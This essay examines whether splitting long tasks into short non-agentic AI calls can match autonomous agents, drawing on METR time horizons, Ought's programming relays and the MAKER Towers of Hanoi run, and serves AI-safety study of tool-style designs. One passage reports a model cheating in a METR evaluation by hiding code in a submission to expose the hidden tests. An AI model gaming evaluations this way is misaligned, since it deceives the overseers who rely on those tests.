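# Whether splitting long tasks into short AI calls can match autonomous AI agents

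## The question and how to measure an answer

Decomposition is the division of a task into subtasks, including their order and the links between them. It matters in AI safety because of a proposal to use large language models, programs that take in and return text, with little autonomy. A person remains responsible for the goal, splits the work into pieces that would each take someone a few minutes, and gives them to the model one request at a time. In software development, the usual alternative is now to give the model the whole task and let it work until it stops. It is an open question whether the small requests can produce the same result and how much of the person's time they take.

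### One repair done three ways

Suppose a web shop's export script writes dates in American order, so the accounts show an invoice due on 3 April as due on 4 March. The shop wants the script fixed and a test added that would catch the fault if it came back.

A developer can do this with a few separate requests. She finds the function that writes the dates, pastes it into a request, and copies the corrected version into the project. A *call* is one request and its response, with no action by the model in between. When she runs the project's tests, one fails because an import script elsewhere still reads dates in the old order. Her second request has to contain the error message, the import script and the function from the first request, since nothing carries over between calls. A model that people use only in this way is *non-agentic*, meaning that it keeps no goal or memory between calls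 and takes no actions itself. The text available to the model during a call is its *context*, and the information about the work so far that the next step requires is the *state*. Here the developer keeps the state in her head and her files, and copies the relevant part into the context for each call.

The shop's developers could also write a program for repairs of this kind. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of files, and prompts it to identify the file at fault. It then sends that file, prompts the model for an edit, applies the edit and runs the tests. This is a *workflow*, a sequence of calls whose order people fixed in advance. It runs without a person operating it. But when the failing test points to the import script, the program has no step for going back unless the developers included one.

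An *agent* gets the bug report and access to the project. The model runs in a loop and chooses each step itself. It searches for the date function, edits it, runs the tests and reads the failure. It then opens the import script, a second file that nobody had told it about, changes that too, runs the tests again and stops.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to execute a given plan, from autonomy, the capacity to form one. A workflow has plenty of agency but little autonomy, because a developer hardcoded its logic. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction. On the paper's scale of automation, turning a planned change into code is Level 2, and turning a technical goal into a plan of changes is Level 3. The developer who makes separate requests does the Level 3 work herself and leaves the Level 2 work to the model.

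*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, points out that when people break a task into steps in advance, the model doesn't have to plan, results vary less, and the designers can build in checks for weaknesses they know about. However, the same steps then apply to every input. A model that chooses its own steps can fit them to the problem, though it may skip a necessary subtask or add an unnecessary one. A developer who makes the calls herself can change the plan after every answer, but she has to be present throughout the task.

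### Why anyone wants the split, and Gwern's objection

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), described advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, rather than one general agent with its own goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In both designs, the model answers bounded requests and people decide how to use the answers. A system that holds no long-term goals and takes no actions has fewer ways to pursue something its users did not want.

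The idea is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky called it "tool AI" in 2011 and used Google Maps as his example. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. A driver who dislikes the route Google Maps suggests can reject it before setting off.

The best-known case against the idea is the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues partly on safety grounds that a person who checks every answer will still miss things, that a summary can leave out the one drawback that mattered, and that users check less as they come to trust the tool. The main argument is that agents will outperform tools, and it has two parts, one about economics and one about intelligence.

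The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the more there is to gain by removing the person. Gwern's historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

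Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern expects the agent to be better, because choosing what to look at next helps it find good answers. For example, a medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. In the date repair, the useful choice was to open the import script, and the only reason to do so came from the failed test.

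The proof shows that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, but not how large the gap is. It also compares an agent with a tool alone, whereas the proposals pair the tool with a person, who can make the adaptive choices herself, as the developer did when she read the test failure. Much of the argument from intelligence then becomes the economic argument, because the choices still get made, but by someone slower who has to be paid. Whether this handicap is ruinous or tolerable depends on how often the person has to step in and for how long.

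### How long a task an agent can finish

Any comparison with autonomous agents requires a measure of *autonomous performance*, the rate at which an agent completes whole tasks with no human help after the initial request. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes these rates as a *time horizon*. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

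The procedure has two steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as human time *t* rises:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log t)))

The fit gives the constants *a* and *b*. The curve crosses one half where a = b·log t, so the 50% horizon is exp(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

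In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR has since published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Sixteen hours is therefore best read as a minimum for the strongest models on well-defined software work.

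Even this lower bound is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and included the uncertainty in the human times. The growth rate hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting the test environment, for instance by hiding code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. That exploit requires a loop, because the model has to submit something and read what comes back.

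METR's choice of tasks matters even more for this question, because some features of the tasks make them hard to split and others make splitting easier. METR picks coherent tasks that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such tasks are about as hard to split as METR could make them. But they come with a clear written description and an automatic test of success, and they need little *tacit knowledge*, which is what an experienced worker knows about a project but has not written down. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire. Anyone splitting one of these tasks would already have half the *specification*, the written statement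 of what each piece must produce and under which constraints.

Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that work the 50% horizon is a few hours at most. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The success rate that split calls have to match can therefore be far lower on a company's own tasks than on METR's.

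### What would count as matching an agent

The claim that split calls "recover" an agent's results has at least three meanings. It can mean equal success on the same task, which is a weak standard because a skilled person could meet it by ignoring the model and doing the work herself. It can mean equal success with an acceptable amount of human labour, which the safety proposals must achieve if anyone is to adopt them. Or it can mean equal success in the same elapsed time. Agents work several times faster than people, so a method that waits for a person between calls will usually fail this third standard on sequential work, though a firm with no deadline might not care.

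All three comparisons share a confound, because the person who divides the task also contributes skill. The developer who pasted the import script into her second request had already diagnosed the fault, so the model only had to write the fix. If she succeeds where an agent fails, the reason may be her ten years of experience. An experiment can separate the effects of skill and division by timing the same person without a model, or by giving her finished plan to somebody who could not have written it. Research on factored cognition goes further and lets no participant see the whole problem. A fair test would also give the agent some of the expert's time, because an agent that can ask her two questions has an advantage over one working alone.

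### The labour account

*Human labour* is the time a person spends planning, writing requests, supplying context, checking answers and joining them together. For a task cut into N calls it comes to

H = P + N·(s + c + k) + J

where P is the planning time, J the time to join the results, and s, c and k the times to specify one subtask, supply its context and check its answer.

A task at the 16-hour horizon contains 192 units of five minutes. If specifying, supplying context and checking take the person two minutes per call, the calls take 6.4 hours of her time. At five minutes each, they take 16 hours and save her no time. Adding an hour for planning and another for joining the results raises the two-minute case to 8.4 hours and lowers the break-even point from five minutes a call to just under four and a half. By Amdahl's law, two minutes of overhead on a five-minute unit limits her to two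 and a half times the speed she would reach alone, even if the model answers instantly.

Longer units change the sum a good deal. The hours below are for the calls alone, without planning and joining.

| Length of unit | Calls in 16 hours of work | At 2 minutes a call | At 5 minutes a call | At 12 minutes a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 192 | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | 38.4 hours |
| 15 minutes | 64 | 2.1 hours | 5.3 hours | 12.8 hours |
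| 30 minutes | 32 | 1.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

Some evidence suggests that longer units would be only slightly less reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. If that carries over to single calls, cutting a half-hour subtask into six pieces multiplies the overhead with almost no gain in reliability. It may not carry over, because a half-hour programming task often includes running the code and reading the error, which an agent can do but a single call cannot.

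Skipping the checks saves time but makes an error likely. If each of 192 answers has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about one in seven. Checking catches the errors, but some calls then have to be repeated. If one answer in five fails its check and the user has to redo each failed request in full, the average number of calls rises from 192 to 240, and the total time rises from 6.4 hours to 8. When the agents' time horizon doubles to 32 hours, the number of five-minute calls needed to match them also doubles.

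Agents take up human time too, mostly in review. Hassan and colleagues cite a retest of AI-written fixes on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bug reports, in which 29.6% of the plausible-looking fixes were wrong or broke something else. Suppose briefing an agent on the 16-hour task takes half an hour, reviewing its work takes two hours, and one run in two succeeds. A person who reruns the agent until it succeeds spends five hours on average. That is not far below the 6.4 hours for five-minute calls, and well above the 2.7 hours for half-hour calls that each take five minutes of human time. Rerunning the agent does not always work, though. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, failed on every run for about a third of the tasks near that length. On a task like that, the developer ends up reading the code herself.

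## Ten-minute programming relays between people

The labour account assumes that somebody can cut a 16-hour task into 192 five-minute pieces. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking in general this way. They would break a difficult problem into subtasks, and break those down again, until each piece is self-contained enough for someone who doesn't know the whole problem to solve. If the problem is in physics, someone who has never seen it, and doesn't even know that it concerns physics, should be able to do one of the pieces. Ordinary division of labour is less strict, since an engineer who designs a car's battery knows that she is working on a car.

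### Why iterated amplification depends on it

Researchers in AI safety took up the hypothesis because of a proposed training method. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on questions too hard for any person to answer or grade. A person, H, receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and puts it to the model, X. After several subquestions, H answers the original question. H working with several copies of X is written Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to give Amplify^H(X)'s answers directly, and H repeats the process with the improved model.

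At first X answers at random, so H has to answer questions without its help. X learns to copy her simplest answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to copy those answers too. If every question splits in two, *n* rounds approximate a tree of about 2^n small pieces of work, although nobody carries out the whole tree.

The method only makes progress if H with several copies of X does better than X alone. If some important kind of work is hard to split, the trained model will be weak at it, and competing developers will prefer a stronger model trained less cautiously. Whether the assembled system can compete therefore depends on factored cognition, but its safety is a separate question.

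Christiano and colleagues tried the training on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program split the problems in place of H, so Christiano and colleagues noted that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

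*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplification step as a person answering a question with access to a model. The developer with the date bug was doing almost the same thing. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, set out to test whether people could break tasks into small pieces, and it used people to work on those pieces too.

### The relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a programming relay for Ought. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically and whose puzzles require some mathematics and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes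 and the code. The relay continued until somebody had the right answer. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. A slightly earlier count by Ought (2018) gives 281 attempts, or about seven ten-minute turns per problem. Ought estimates that a capable player working alone would have solved all 40 in 13 to 60 hours.

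Players spent much of their time reading. Some opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and their ten minutes ran out before they had finished it. If a problem takes one person W minutes alone, and each turn of T minutes loses r minutes to reading and writing notes, the relay takes W·T/(T − r) minutes. A one-hour problem in ten-minute turns therefore takes two hours if r is five minutes and five hours if r is eight. If r reaches ten, the relay never finishes. With half-hour turns and eight minutes lost in each, the same problem takes about 82 minutes. The notes also get longer as the relay goes on, so r tends to grow unless somebody spends a turn shortening them.

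Players began putting labels in square brackets and striking out dead ends so that later players would know what to skip. On a puzzle about triples of primes, some players spent their whole turn cleaning up the notes and writing down next steps. A programmer working alone also keeps notes, but she rarely has to make them clear to a stranger who has only ten minutes.

The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. Their puzzle was about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept true-or-false flags for the digits, and one line wrongly set the flag for a number's first digit to false. That line was still there when the last player stopped, and it is probably why the chain didn't solve the puzzle. Finding the bug required understanding both the mathematics and the code, which was hard in ten minutes. Players also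 had no good reason to trust code from strangers, and Ought found that earlier players sometimes introduced bugs. One habit that seemed to help was writing tests for each subproblem, so that the next player could rely on the code that solved it.

The relay did better when a piece of work needed no understanding of the rest. One problem about primes required a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without following the overall solution. The relay solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns, or half an hour at most, which is about as fast as one person. Some failures were close. Thirteen attempts at another puzzle produced an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth.

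Ought tentatively concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles than one person, but it did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone. Players divided their time among many problems, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns, so a good solo player might not have solved those in the same time either. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions. New players also tried to make as much progress as possible in their own ten minutes. They usually needed several attempts to learn that the group did better when each player made a small contribution and left the work in order for the next.

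Four out of 40 is therefore a poor estimate of what a practised team could do. The time lost to reading is better evidence, because even an expert needs time to read ten pages. The players were free to change the plan at every handover, so a rigid plan can't explain their failures.

### Trees of questions

Relay players can look at everything and are limited only by time. Ought's other experiments used a program called Mosaic, which was designed to hide most of the problem from each participant. A participant saw a single question and could either answer it or pose subquestions, which went to other participants in separate workspaces. The answers passed back up the resulting tree of questions. Participants could work on different branches at the same time, whereas relay players had to wait for each other.

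In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people tried Mosaic in seven one-hour sessions. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Ought reported that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, which is at least six times as long. If several people were working throughout, the increase in total labour was even greater. Ought blamed the overhead and expected that participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more time and practice. It also thought the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so a scheduling program took over.

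A sixfold slowdown would not necessarily make iterated amplification impractical. Christiano and colleagues accepted that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. In their scheme, the model learns to produce the final answer by any method, so the problem only has to be split up during training. A person who splits her work into AI calls doesn't train a model this way, so she faces the slowdown again on every project. She would avoid part of it, though, because a model would do the small pieces, which people did in Mosaic along with the coordination.

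In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of answers. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honestly reporting a critic's opinion of an album. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started the same contest again with a different judge. These trees also became very large. In the worst case, the tree was still unfinished after two months, when 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

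Ought (2020) then tried much smaller trees, using 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert, of which 24 were true and 25 false. An expert who had read the review supported each claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge rated one step of the argument without seeing the other steps. If any step looked weak, the claim counted as false.

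| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, each with quotations | 69% |

Someone who called every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought chose its cut-offs after seeing the data, and a different choice lowered the 69% to 55%. The experiment gives some evidence that people who each see one step can catch a bad argument. It gives little evidence that splitting the argument further, into subclaims, makes them better at it, because the judges who weighed subclaims also had more text to read.

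The mistakes are more informative for anyone who checks work in pieces. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which suggested that they were at high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues to this were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. At one setting of the cut-offs, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. Its absence was hard to see from the quotations, and the opposing expert could not quote something that wasn't in the review.

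After this Ought turned to forecasting and to Elicit, a research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers.

### One person who sees the whole project

A player in these experiments is more like the model than like the developer directing it. She arrives knowing nothing about the problem, works from what others wrote down, and leaves after one short contribution. Nobody in the relay did the developer's job of remembering the earlier answers and choosing the next request. A developer in charge of the 41-player problem could have spent an uninterrupted hour on the faulty program and would have known which parts she had already tested.

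Before the Mosaic sessions, Ought planned to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when participants are truly isolated than when one person does the entire breakdown. The sessions compared isolated groups with people who answered the questions alone, so they did not measure this difference. It is more relevant to a person directing a model than the comparison the sessions made, because she does the entire breakdown and only the model is isolated.

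The relay therefore probably understates what the developer could achieve. A model can also read ten pages in seconds, although it may lose track of something in them. Her subtasks can be larger than the relay's if Fithian's result for half-hour tasks carries over to single calls. She still has to supply the context, but she already knows what matters and only has to copy it into each request, whereas relay players had to search the notes for it.

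The relay's lessons about good and bad subtasks also apply to models. A primality test suits a single call for the same reason it suited a ten-minute turn: one sentence specifies it, and a short list of known primes catches most errors. A bug hunt is harder to hand over because it requires the whole program and an understanding of its purpose. Both fit easily into one request for a Project Euler puzzle, but they may not for a large company's software, in which case the developer has to guess which files contain the fault before asking about it.

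She also understands the whole project only as long as she keeps up with it. If she approves 192 answers one at a time, she can miss a gap that no single answer reveals, as the judges of the film reviews did. If she pastes in code she hasn't understood and the program gives a wrong answer, she will be in much the same position as the forty-first player.

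## A million one-move calls on the Towers of Hanoi

Players in Ought's relay spent much of each ten-minute turn reading. A task requires little reading if each step depends on only a few lines of information, and a program can then hand out the steps without human help. The most extreme example so far uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

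### Why one long answer fails

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Towers of Hanoi in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models had to list all the moves in one response. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues recount in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. Some critics blamed the limit on response length, according to *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), but Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) maintains that the models failed beyond about eight disks even when they had room to finish.

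A small error rate per move would produce a collapse like this. A model that gets 99% of moves right and never corrects a mistake will complete the 63 moves for six disks 53% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

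This formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which then tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. To measure execution, the carrying out of a plan, separately from planning, the researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best of the seven in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning.

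Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but wrong answers still reduced their accuracy.

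Reasoning before each answer helped Qwen3 models, which did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. For a model not trained to reason this way, deleting all but the most recent turns helped. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, partly because the extra text filled up the context. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated agent failures on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, although they warn that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

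Separate calls go further than deleting old turns, because an earlier mistake can affect a call only by way of the state it receives.

### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin built MAKER, a system that uses a separate call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next prompt.

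At one point in the twenty-disk puzzle, for example, disk 1 has just moved to the first peg. Disk 13 is alone on the second peg, and disk 2 is on top of the third. The only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1 is to put disk 2 on disk 13.

The program sends the same prompt several times, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer leads every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the position both match exactly.

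Before the vote, the program discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or breaks the required format. In tests, about 10% of responses over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. One model's response wrongly treated a disk underneath disk 1 as free to move, listed three "only legal" moves, and repeated the same arguments until it ran out of tokens. A programmer would normally repair a badly formatted answer, but Meyerson and colleagues requested a new one because they found that bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. Their format check also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once.

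Meyerson and colleagues refer to the model in each of these calls as a "microagent", but the calls are non-agentic and MAKER is a workflow.

### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose a call is right with probability p and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The swapped sequence is ((1−p)/p)^k times as likely as the original, because it has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

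A task of s steps with m steps in each call requires s/m votes, and the right answer has to win all of them:

P(success) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

Here are the results for twenty disks, with one move per call and 99.9% accuracy per move.

| Required lead, k | Chance that every move is right | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10^456 | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 |

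Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on any one move about a thousand times less likely, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, and the total cost grows as s·ln s. Less accurate models can work too, but they need a larger lead and more calls. A model that is right nine times in ten needs a lead of eight, and about ten calls per move, for a 95% chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle.

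The cost rises much faster if each call has to make many moves. Votes are only useful when answers match, and a call that makes m moves gets all of them right with probability p^m. The wrong answers go wrong in different places and seldom match each other. Measured in single-move calls, the expected cost is approximately

s·k / (p^(m−1)·(2p−1))

and this grows exponentially in m. At 99.9% accuracy, the factor 1/p^(m−1) is 1.1 for 100 moves per call, 2.7 for 1,000 and about 22,000 for 10,000. The success formula hides this penalty. It even makes longer calls look safer, because fewer votes have to go right, and it ignores all wrong answers except the most common one. With k = 1 the first answer always wins, so the formula then makes sense only for one move per call.

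These figures don't show that every step needs its own call. Cutting the puzzle into pieces of 100 moves would add only a tenth to the cost if the model stayed 99.9% accurate on each move, though a model that answers without reasoning probably wouldn't. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Addition may be easier than the Towers of Hanoi, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, but the results suggest that a strong reasoning model can handle many steps in one call. Making fewer calls would help a person who spends two minutes on each one far more than it would help MAKER's program.

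### The run and its cost

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random moves from the puzzle. Small, cheap models were about as accurate on a single move as more advanced reasoning models, and accuracy hardly changed as the number of disks increased. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable. Using the formula, they calculated that they needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success.

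MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move took at least three votes, so the run needed at least 3.1 million calls. Since even the shortest responses were about 256 tokens long, the model must have written more than 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, because few moves needed a fourth.

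At two minutes of human time per move, doing this by hand would take 35,000 hours, or about 17 working years. MAKER requires almost no human time per call because the same template specifies every move, the program supplies the state, and voting replaces human checking. People have to write the template and the program, but that would take about the same work for a thousand moves as for a million. In the 16-hour software task, by contrast, each of the 192 pieces may need its own specification.

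Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution to a problem that a single agent cannot solve. However, they compare it with a model that has no tools and writes out every move itself. An agent that can run code could solve the puzzle with a short program that generates all million moves. They acknowledge that such a program is easy to write and say they aimed to study how reliability changes with length. The run therefore shows that splitting a task can overcome a model's small errors, but not that split calls can match an agent with ordinary tools.

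They also see a safety benefit, because a call with a narrow purpose and little information is easier to confine and audit, and smaller models may be less capable of harm. Here, a person could do the audit in a few minutes by reading the template and the program, without looking at any of the three million answers.

### What people supplied

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces ideas, plans and strategies, from execution, which follows them. MAKER tests only execution, and Cognizant names planning and idea generation as the next step. People supplied the strategy in every prompt, but this probably helped only a little, since models usually suggest the same strategy on their own.

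The other choices mattered more. People decided that each step would be one disk move and that each call needed only the previous move and the current position. They also had a strategy that determines the correct move in every position, which gave them an answer key that few real projects have. They used this key to measure each model's accuracy before the run and to choose k.

The date repair in the web shop has almost none of these advantages. The developer could not have listed the steps in advance, and the state of a large project may not fit in a prompt at all, while the position of twenty disks fits in a line or two.

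Her answers are also hard to count as votes. Two correct versions of the date function might use different variable names or handle an empty field differently, and an exact comparison would count them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, although that model can also make mistakes. Running each version against the tests would avoid the comparison, but somebody has to write the tests.

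Parts of her project would still suit the method. Once she has decided how dates should look, converting 5,000 old records is a known procedure with a small state and one right answer per record. However, she would normally write a script for that. MAKER would be more useful if the records contained free text that a simple script couldn't interpret, such as "the Tuesday after Easter". Even then, many records might be ambiguous, and calls to the same model could return the same wrong date.

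### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

The voting formula assumes that errors in separate calls are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move had an error in both runs. This is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run contains only about ten errors. Zero overlaps would not be surprising even if a second call repeated one mistake in ten.

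The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those responses removed some of the repeated errors, which helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

The hardest move, putting disk 2 on disk 13, took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model read the list for the third peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but a slightly stronger tendency to misread the list would have ruined the run. More votes help only if the right answer is already the most likely one. If a model gave the right answer to some step only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer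 led by three would pick the right one 23% of the time, and voting until one led by ten would pick it less than 2% of the time.

On less mechanical questions, models often make the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three different models judge how prediction-market questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the errors were strongly correlated, and voting added only about one percentage point. MAKER, by contrast, gets all its votes from a single model.

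Adding more voters cannot solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each judgement as a component shared by all voters plus noise private to each. A large vote averages out the noise but not the shared component, so some error always remains. In this model, if each voter is right 82% of the time and the shared component accounts for four fifths of the variation, the majority vote is right only about 85% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

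Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running totals, with Gemma3 12B, but it helped only slightly. The same model did far better when it used the same number of tokens to write out its reasoning. Voting probably helped less than it did in MAKER partly because all the votes shared the same conversation, including its earlier errors, and came from a model answering without reasoning. Voting works best on a step the model already gets right almost every time.

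### Tasks without a ready-made procedure

Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at having the model split the task. In their multiplication test, some calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The program repeated this up to five levels deep, then combined the answers, again by vote. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model had to find the plan itself, but multiplication has well-known procedures and a single right answer, so most of the conditions that helped in the Towers of Hanoi still held.

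Contest mathematics depends less on a fixed procedure. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro often needed more than 20,000 tokens for a hard problem in the style of an American high-school contest, and sometimes ran out of tokens before finishing. When similar problems were split, two to four steps of about 4,000 tokens each were often enough. The paper calls this a preliminary observation and makes no general claim about cost. These steps were much larger than MAKER's, since each could contain pages of reasoning.

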